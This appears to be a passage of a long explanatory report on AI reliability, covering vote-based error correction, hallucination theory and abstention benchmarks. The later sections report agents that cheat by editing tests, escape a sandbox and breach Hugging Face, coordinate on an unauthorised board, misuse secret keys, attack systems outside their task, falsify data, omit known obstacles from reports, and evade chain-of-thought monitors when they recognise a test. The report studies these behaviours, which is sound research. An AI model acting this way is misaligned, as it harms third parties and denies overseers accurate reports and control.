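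METR's data suggest that shared errors are common, at least for whole tasks. GPT-5 failed all six attempts at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, so voting among those attempts could not have helped. Voting also requires answers that software can compare. Software can tell whether two moves in a board game are the same, but three reports on the same question will differ in wording and emphasis, and somebody has to decide which of them agree.

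The most impressive result for voting comes from the MAKER experiment. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system of language models solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. A system that got each move right 99% of the time and couldn't correct its mistakes would have effectively no chance of getting them all right.

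The researchers divided the puzzle as finely as possible, so that each agent made one move. The agent saw only the current position of the disks and an overall strategy that the researchers had written into the prompt. Agents voted on every move until one option led by a set number of votes, and the system discarded replies with signs of trouble, such as faulty formatting.

If errors are independent, requiring a lead of a few votes makes a wrong move very unlikely to win. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time and all the wrong votes go to one alternative. If the system waits for a lead of three votes, the wrong move wins about once in a million steps, so the whole million-step puzzle succeeds about a third of the time. If it waits for a lead of four, the wrong move wins about once in 96 million steps, and the puzzle succeeds 99% of the time.

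MAKER is therefore a counterexample to the claim that language models must fail on long tasks because errors compound. It shows much less about hard problems, because the strategy was already known, each position contained all the information needed for the next move, and a short conventional program can solve the same puzzle without a language model. The researchers chose this setting to study execution separately from planning.

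METR would probably not count the puzzle as a very long task, because it excludes work that people could easily split into independent pieces. Its typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. To apply MAKER's method there, someone would first have to divide the work into steps small enough to vote on, and an error in that division would affect every agent that followed it. Some parts of real jobs already consist of small, independent steps, like copying figures from thousands of invoices. Voting can make failures very rare on that work today, provided that the copies of the model don't all make the same mistake, such as misreading a smudged digit.

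### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to turn a system that usually works into one that almost never fails. Google began its project in January 2009, and by October 2010 its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with a person ready to take over. Waymo, the project's successor, did not open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

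Driverless cars did become reliable, within limits. Waymo reports that its cars drove 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to September 2025. It calculates that they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo is assessing its own product, and the comparison depends on how well it matched the roads. Even 127 million miles is too few for a firm conclusion about deaths. American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles, so Waymo would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

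The eleven years between the start of the project and the public service are a poor guide to how long language models will take. A software agent can attempt a million tasks in a simulated office without endangering anyone, and its developers can find rare failures much sooner than they could with a fleet of cars. But Waymo could choose its cities, map them in advance and avoid conditions that its cars handled badly. A company that uses an agent only for payroll can restrict the agent's work in the same way and count failures on the same kind of task every month. A general-purpose assistant accepts whatever its users type, so its developers have to make failure rare on requests they have never seen.

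## Why language models still state falsehoods

People ask general-purpose assistants many questions that the underlying model cannot answer, and the model often responds with a hallucination, a plausible false statement presented as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

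If the way developers train language models makes such errors unavoidable, average success could keep rising without false statements becoming rare, and premise 3 of the trend argument would fail. Some researchers claim to have proved that hallucination is inevitable. Their proofs are sound, but they leave more room for improvement than "inevitable" suggests.

### Why learning to predict text produces errors

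Kalai and colleagues show that a base model, which has learned only to predict text, will produce false statements even if every statement in its training text is true.

They argue that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid, because a model that does so must in effect reject all the invalid ones. To make this exact, they turn the language model into a judge. The judge's test is half valid statements from the same source as the training text and half plausible falsehoods picked at random. The judge accepts a statement only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible falsehoods.

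Each kind of mistake by the judge reveals probability that the model gives to falsehoods:

- When the judge accepts a falsehood, the model gives that falsehood a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it will sometimes write it.
- When the judge rejects true statements, the model gives each of them very little probability. But training makes the model give rejected statements as a group about as much probability as they have in the training text. There are too few true statements in the group to take up all of it, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

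Adding up both kinds gives

error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where |*V*| is the number of valid responses, and *δ* is the gap between the total probability the model gives to accepted statements and their share of the training text. Ordinary training pushes *δ* towards zero. As long as there is a gap, the model could predict the text better by scaling those probabilities up or down.

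A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"), so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.5%. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time and *δ* is zero, the model is wrong at least 19.5% of the time.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can know one only if the training text mentions it. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will be asked about a fact that was not in its training text. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she saw only once. The chance that her next sighting is of a new species is then about 20%.

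If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well have memorised the facts that appear once, but their number is a guide to how many similar facts the text leaves out.

The exact theorem's lower bound on the error rate subtracts some terms that shrink as the training data grow. If 20% of facts appear once and *δ* is zero, the bound is about 8% for a million training examples and 19% for a billion.

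This floor applies only to facts without a pattern, and it would fall if developers found training text that covered more of those facts. Better models can eliminate other errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, probably in part because its tokens are chunks such as "EEP" rather than single letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

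What counts as a hallucination also depends on how a fact is defined. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, treats a statement as a fact only if the source of the training text contains it. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks, such as a new theorem. The 2025 version avoids this by dividing statements directly into valid ones and errors.

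Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program with a calculator and a database of answers to fixed questions, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. The theorem allows this because the program's replies don't resemble the training text, which makes *δ* large. Developers could make a language model behave somewhat more like this program after the first stage of training, and Kalai and colleagues explain separately why developers haven't gone further.

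### How grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions. The o4-mini model was wrong 75% of the time, although it appeared more accurate than a small GPT-5 model. The GPT-5 model declined to answer much more often and made fewer mistakes.

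Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A right answer would earn 1 point and "I don't know" 0, while a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, its expected score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.)

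| Chance of being right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

Some school examinations already work this way. Kalai and colleagues want to add the rule to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because one more specialised hallucination test would have little influence while dozens of other tests reward guessing. They also want the instructions to state the threshold, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is to each test without having to guess the penalty for a mistake.

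This argument shows which answer scores best, but not how many hallucinations would disappear if the scoring changed. That depends on how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Take a model that is right on 70 of 100 questions. If its confidence separates them perfectly, it can withhold the 30 wrong answers and keep all the right ones. If its confidence is uninformative, withholding half its answers leaves about 35 right and 15 wrong, so it loses more than two correct answers for every error it avoids. The Princeton study of agents found that the confidence of the most accurate model on GAIA was close to uninformative.

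### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the stronger claim that every language model will hallucinate, whatever its training method. It defines hallucination as any disagreement with a "ground truth function" that gives the one correct output for each input.

The proof is a version of Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. It numbers all the models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. To make every model wrong infinitely often, the proof defines the correct answer to each question as something that differs from the answers of all the models up to that number. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and every question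 after it.

But these "correct" answers are correct only because they contradict the models. The theorem implies that every model would get some possible set of truths wrong, though a model could still be right about everything in the actual world. The theorem also applies to a flawless calculator program, since its answers always differ from those of a function that adds one to the program's answer.

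The theorem also gives no error rate. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point out that an infinite set of questions can have an arbitrarily small probability of being asked. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but its users would hardly ever notice. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough good training data and some knowledge of how long the questions will be, a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, even where Xu's theorem holds.

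Their result doesn't show that this is practical. It assumes no pattern in the correct answers, so in the worst case the training data would have to include nearly every question that users are likely to ask. Models still have trouble with facts that never appear in their training text, as Kalai and colleagues' theorem implies they should. But Suzuki and colleagues are right that when a chatbot invents a court case, the cause is its data or training, and a diagonal argument doesn't explain the error.

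Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers cannot hallucinate, and that their general theorem does not apply to a model that gets information from a database or search engine. But abstaining only partly solves the problem, because a model that answers even one question outside its training data can still be wrong about it in some possible world.

Some of their narrower results concern real tasks. No program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, can list every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet, because there are 2^*n* of them. For 40 letters, that is more than a trillion strings. People can't write out the list either, and a sensible reply would be that it is too long. These results are a good reason to doubt a model's claim to have done such a calculation without external tools, but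 they don't explain why models get birthdays wrong.

### When larger models stopped declining to answer

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared successive models in several families as developers made them larger and trained them to follow instructions. The early models often avoided questions, whereas the later ones avoided far fewer and much more often gave answers that looked sensible but were wrong.

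A model can become more accurate and make more errors at the same time. Suppose an older model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor answers 60 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The successor is twice as accurate but gives 15 more false answers.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the models generally did better on questions that people considered easy. But the researchers found no range of easy questions on which the models either made no errors or made only errors that people reliably caught. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Wout Schellaert concludes that user supervision is not the solution, since people rely on the models too much and fail to recognise wrong answers.

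The models in the study are now several generations old. The study also includes dozens of examples of similar faults in newer models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it describes these examples as anecdotal, and even those models date from 2024.

More recent evidence shows that specific faults can disappear. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), describes a study by Owen Queen and a colleague at Stanford. They took 50 widely cited quirks of language models, from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, and gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half the quirks had practically vanished, on average about 16 months after a paper first described them. The newest models hardly ever invented references.

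However, three of the faults had become worse, and about 60% were still noticeable two years after publication. Widely cited faults may also disappear faster than others, because developers know about them and can train models to avoid them.

### How often current models guess

In November 2025, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a large benchmark that penalises wrong answers. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering, and test what models know without looking anything up. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore loses 1 point, which corresponds to a threshold of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' rule.

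The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%, because it guessed on the only question it didn't know. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it should abstain, and is by itself a poor guide to how many of the model's answers are false.

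Artificial Analysis runs the AA-Omniscience benchmark. At the start of November 2026, its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% of questions right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54 against Fable's 46, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures, including how the two models would score if mistakes were penalized more heavily.

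| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Withheld or partial | 10% | 37% |
| Share of full answers that are right | 76% | 93% |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | 59 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 2 | 45 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −130 | 18 |

Fable scores higher on an ordinary benchmark, but Carbon scores higher when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns. The scores for the larger penalties may somewhat understate both models' performance, since either model might answer more cautiously if the instructions stated the penalty.

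Carbon also tends to abstain when its answer would be wrong. If a model with Fable's results withheld answers at random until it was wrong on only 5% of questions, it would be right on only about 15%. Carbon is right on 59%, so the way it decides when to abstain distinguishes right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly and either declined to answer about half or given only partial answers.

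How often a model guesses doesn't depend only on how capable it is. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) quotes hallucination rates from the benchmark in June: 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2, a smaller model with freely available weights. By the arithmetic above, Fable 5.1's rate in November was about 69%, higher than Fable 5's in June. The question set changed between those months, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that Anthropic's most accurate models are steadily learning to abstain.

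Net scores have nevertheless risen a great deal. When the benchmark came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored slightly above zero. A year later, the best score was 54, on a version from which the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

### What happens when models can search

Searching the web should help most with arbitrary facts, because a model can look up a birthday that its training text never mentioned. It can't help when the search finds nothing useful and the model guesses anyway, or when the model miscalculates.

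*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations that began with 950 questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and coding. The models had to cite sources for their factual claims, and an automated judge retrieved and checked the sources. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and 30% with it. Search lowered GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate from 53.8% to 38.2%.

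Both models date from late 2025, so current ones may do better. The percentages also measure something different from AA-Omniscience's. Fan and colleagues count claims that the cited source doesn't support, and some of those claims may be true.

On research questions, search reduced the share of Opus 4.5's references that were faulty from 38.6% to 7%, and the share of claims that the source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. A user who checks only that a cited paper exists will therefore miss most of the remaining errors. This may also be true of newer models that have stopped inventing references.

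Longer reasoning did not reliably help. The Decoder reports that models that reasoned more wrote longer, more detailed answers, and the extra claims gave them more chances to be wrong.

### A trade-off that is improving

There is no good evidence that systems that can abstain or look things up have an error rate they can never get below. Kalai and colleagues proved such a limit only for base models, and the theorem of Xu and colleagues sets no rate. Carbon's 5% error rate on difficult questions, without search, is already low. It is still far from one error in a thousand, and no theorem shows that it will get there.

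Only part of the recent improvement comes from models abstaining more. In April, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% of questions answered correctly. Given its hallucination rate of 86%, it answered about 37% incorrectly and abstained on only 6%. Carbon had slightly more right answers and about an eighth as many wrong ones, on a harder set of questions. Making a model abstain more still loses some right answers, but fewer than before for each wrong answer avoided.

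The value of abstaining depends on what the user can do next. Someone who gets "I don't know" from a chatbot can look elsewhere. An agent that lacks a fact it needs three days into a week-long task has to stop, ask, and wait for a reply. That is usually better than basing the rest of the work on an invented figure, but METR's time horizons would not show the difference, because an agent that admits it cannot finish gets the same score as one that hands over work containing a false number.

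## Whether more capable models are safer to rely on

A false number in an agent's report is usually an honest mistake, meaning the agent tried to do what its user asked and got something wrong. Agents can also fail in ways that depend less on their skill at the task. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program that calculates staff pay. If the agent misreads a tax rule, that is an honest mistake. If it repairs the program correctly but uses a colleague's password to install it on the live system, it has exceeded its authority. If it leaves the program broken and edits the tests so that they pass, that is reward hacking.

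Premise 3 of the trend argument requires failures to become tolerable as well as rare. More capable models make fewer honest mistakes almost by definition. It is less clear that they cheat or exceed their authority less often, because both can take skill, and a weaker agent might never have found the password.

### Rarer failures can do more harm

Expected harm is the chance of a failure times the harm it causes. Suppose an agent drafts replies to customers' complaints and a person reviews every draft. The agent gets 4% of them wrong, and each error costs $10 of the reviewer's time, so the expected loss is $0.40 per draft. A better agent gets only 0.5% wrong, so the company lets it pay refunds without review, where an error costs $400. If its error rate stays the same, the expected loss rises to $2 per refund.

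| | Chance of failure | Cost of a failure | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, drafts only | 4% | $10 | $0.40 |
| New agent, drafts only | 0.5% | $10 | $0.05 |
| New agent, unreviewed refunds | 0.5% | $400 | $2.00 |

The new agent fails an eighth as often but does five times as much harm per task. Its failure rate would have to fall to 0.1% to bring the harm back to 40 cents per task. The company may still be right to trust it if having a person handle each refund would cost more than the agent's failures do. Greater capability would have made the agent safer if its job had stayed the same, but people tend to give better models bigger jobs, as OpenAI's researchers have done.

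Permissions limit the harm from honest mistakes, since an agent that can only write drafts can't send a payment by mistake. They protect less well against an agent that exceeds its authority, because the harm then depends on what the agent can get into. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes how quickly models have become better at breaking into networks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. When told to break in, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. UK AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and the simulation did not show whether a good security team would have caught the models.

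### How training can teach cheating

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores above average. If 15 of a model's 16 attempts at a very hard problem fail, and the other passes because the model edited the tests, training makes the model more likely to cheat next time.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Siegel and Turpin compare such a model to a student who writes what an opinionated professor wants to hear. They think this habit is extremely difficult to remove when the problems are hard, and it may also spread to other behaviour. Fox News' *When AI cheats* reports an experiment at Anthropic in which a model that had learned to cheat on puzzles later lied, hid its intentions and told a user not to worry about drinking a little bleach. More varied training and penalties for cheating reduced the problem, though some measures worked better than others.

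Cheating was common among five models from early and mid-2026 that UK AISI tested on security puzzles with clear rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Claude Mythos Preview cheated least, in 7.8% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6%, so its newer models did not clearly improve.

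METR found that Sol broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any other public model it had evaluated. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Sol's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

Newer models from the same companies do much better on a different test. Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, began publishing reward-hacking rates in December. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, but 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also evaluates models privately for AI developers, but it funds these public tests itself and controls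 what it publishes.

The test's 25 scenarios are too few to show that cheating is rare in general, but the differences between developers are very large. Gemini 3.8 Flash is not Google's strongest model, so capability may explain some of the gap, but Sol's record makes it unlikely that capability explains most of it. How a developer trains its models probably matters more.

### The breach of Hugging Face

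In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of difficult security problems. The agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI says it found four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

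After an investigation, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation was scored. If so, the agents exceeded their authority in order to get a better score.

The scale of the attack matters when estimating risk from test runs. A tester who measures how often a single agent misbehaves, and assumes that failures are independent, will conclude that hundreds of agents would almost never misbehave together. That assumption is unsafe for copies of one model, as it is when their attempts are put to a vote, and communication gives agents another way to fail together.

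UK AISI also had a smaller incident, after it told agents to attack a simulated network and gave them real internet access so that they could download tools. It reports that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and Sol took the other two in a single run. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks agents could attack and named several systems they could not. UK AISI meant everything outside the simulation to be off limits, but an agent looking for permission could have read the list of forbidden systems as complete.

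These incidents happened in tests that told agents to attack something, which few customers do. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* also notes that the incidents have largely come from internal evaluations rather than customer use. They are therefore a poor guide to the risk of an ordinary office task. But Hugging Face was not a customer either, and HotNews.ro quotes an Anthropic spokesperson warning that a model isn't safe merely because it stays inside the company.

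### Was GPT-6 Astra safer than its predecessor?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the most detailed evidence that a newer model can behave much better. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The first six rows are OpenAI's own results, and the last two are from Apollo Research and UK AISI, which are independent of OpenAI. The UK AISI figures come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

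| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office software | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Took a seriously objectionable action in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
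| Falsified data in a simulated research task (Apollo) | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed an unrequested attack in simulation (UK AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The planted-target test is especially relevant to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems and put a second copy of the answer somewhere the agent was not supposed to look. Astra never attacked that location, even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on planted targets. If so, the model applied a general lesson about cheating to a new situation. The lower rates also agree with the Princeton group's finding that newer models break fewer rules.

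A UK AISI test suggests the opposite. The institute placed models in a simulated security challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The models could not reach any real system. With the safeguards off, Astra completed an attack on software outside the challenge in more than a quarter of runs, while GPT-5.5 never did.

Some of the increase may be due to greater skill, because the percentages include only completed attacks, not failed attempts. But UK AISI also found more unsanctioned activity of other kinds, so Astra seems to have been more willing to attack as well as more competent.

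OpenAI's system card, first published more than three weeks before UK AISI's report, gives a lower count of 60 attacks in 499 runs (12%), possibly from a different version of the test. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500. Astra also often asked for permission, which neither of the older models did. In real use, a person might have said no, but in the test an automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

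An explicit ban is therefore an easy and effective precaution, but someone has to think of it in advance, and users can't forbid every action that would be a bad idea. OpenAI says that Sol and Astra both tended to assume an action was allowed unless someone had clearly forbidden it.

### When a model behaves well because it is being watched

OpenAI's comparison on replayed coding tasks is the closest of these tests to ordinary work. The company took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Sol and Astra each write a new one while another model simulated the tools. A monitor graded how serious any misbehaviour was. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and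 it took a service's secret key without asking and used it to read messages.

The difference is too large to be explained by chance if the flags are independent. However, the monitor detected misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

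Monitoring also protects users directly, so a model that behaves better but is harder to monitor may be no safer. Suppose an older model attempts something harmful in 10 of every 10,000 tasks and the monitor misses a tenth of those attempts, so one succeeds. If a newer model makes only five attempts but the monitor misses a quarter of them, 1.25 succeed on average. Nobody has published the real figures for this calculation, and OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which the company told Astra to try.

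Another difficulty is that models often recognise a test. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Despite the large fall in falsified data, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. OpenAI recalculated the coding comparison without the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. The difference therefore doesn't depend on those tasks, but the models may have recognised other tests without saying so.

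The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that in most of OpenAI's reported tests, though not the planted-target test, Astra was more likely than Sol to behave well while reasoning about being watched. Such behaviour may not continue when the model thinks it is not being watched.

Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. Astra often considered that UK AISI's environment might be simulated, in which case an attack would harm nobody. If it attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation, the 29.2% figure would be weak evidence about its behaviour in real use. But according to the system card, other companies' models had, in earlier incidents, wrongly concluded that part of a real environment was simulated and then acted out of bounds.

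### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

OpenAI's next model was in some ways less safe to rely on. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on staying within its authority and on reporting its actions to users. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

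GPT-6.1 had become less prone to what Jain called "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. She described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. An agent that works around every obstacle finishes more tasks than one that stops at each, but it will sometimes bypass an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose. Training for a higher success rate could therefore make overreach more common unless the developer also trains against it.

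OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to its summary, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the released model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agentic work. But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting its work. OpenAI also found more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

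If an agent doesn't tell its user that it couldn't run the final checks, the user has less reason to run them, and a small failure can become a serious one. GPT-6.2 became worse at reporting such obstacles even as it became better at following instructions. TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the model followed instructions on 78.1% of especially difficult prompts, up from 62.5% for GPT-6.

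Zvi argues that similar scores on alignment tests mean OpenAI is losing ground, because as models become more capable, the challenge grows and the tests become more misleading. The first reason holds because a model that misbehaves as often as its predecessor can be expected to do more harm if people trust it with more.

### Safety as separate work

OpenAI's models did not consistently behave better as they became more capable in 2026. Sol overreached more than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6.1 did worse than GPT-6 on scope and honesty. The large improvement from Sol to GPT-6 Astra came with changes to the training data and to how OpenAI graded the model during reinforcement learning. One company's models are a small sample, but they fit what OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said when Astra came out, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. He said that a model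 can become very good at achieving a goal and "still act in ways that go against what the person intended".

Capable models can do some of the safety work themselves, which is a better argument for optimism than the claim that safety comes automatically. In an August 2026 study, Anthropic reported that automated researchers had mitigated all ten failures they were assigned. Anthropic also rated the risk from misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intend, as "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. Both are Anthropic's judgements about its own work. The low rating is compatible with Gray Swan's 4.1% rate of reward hacking, because most cheating on a test harms nobody.

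If results like Anthropic's hold up elsewhere, safety work could speed up along with everything else that models help with. But the study started from failures that people had already identified. Help Net Security quotes UK AISI's view that spotting failures that earlier models never showed "remains an urgent and open technical question". The breach of Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents worked together, was one of these new failures.

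The evidence shows that developers can make common kinds of misbehaviour much rarer when they work on them, but it is not good enough to estimate how often a current model would do something disastrous. Testing that directly would take many more realistic runs than anyone has published, on a model that did not know it was being tested. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", and that it now considers it responsible to train its frontier models without live internet access.

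## Why a steady trend does not settle what comes next

The fourth premise of the trend argument is that measured performance will keep rising for long enough, which could mean another 9 to 17 doublings of the time horizon. If models complete half of all 40-hour tasks today and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rough curves used earlier suggest that models would complete 99.9% of those tasks in about three to five years.

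No exponential trend can continue forever. Twyman points out in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at the rate it reached in 2026, it would equal world GDP in early 2028. But knowing that a trend must end doesn't help much in predicting when it will.

### Why the start of a curve doesn't reveal its end

An epidemic grows exponentially at first, then slows as the disease runs out of people to infect. The standard formula for this S-shaped growth is the logistic curve. If time horizons followed one, the horizon at time *t* would be

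*H*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the initial growth rate and *t*₀ is the midpoint, when the horizon reaches half of *K*. Well before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve almost matches the exponential *K*e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)). Dividing one formula by the other shows that the logistic curve falls short of the exponential by exactly *H*/*K*, the fraction of the ceiling it has reached.

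The table shows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours and an initial doubling time of four months.

| Months | Logistic curve | Matching exponential | Shortfall (and share of ceiling) | Growth rate, compared with the initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 10 hours | 1% | 99% |
| 14 | 100 hours | 111 hours | 10% | 90% |
| 20 | 250 hours | 333 hours | 25% | 75% |
| 27 | 500 hours | 1,000 hours | 50% | 50% |
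| 39 | 900 hours | 9,000 hours | 90% | 10% |

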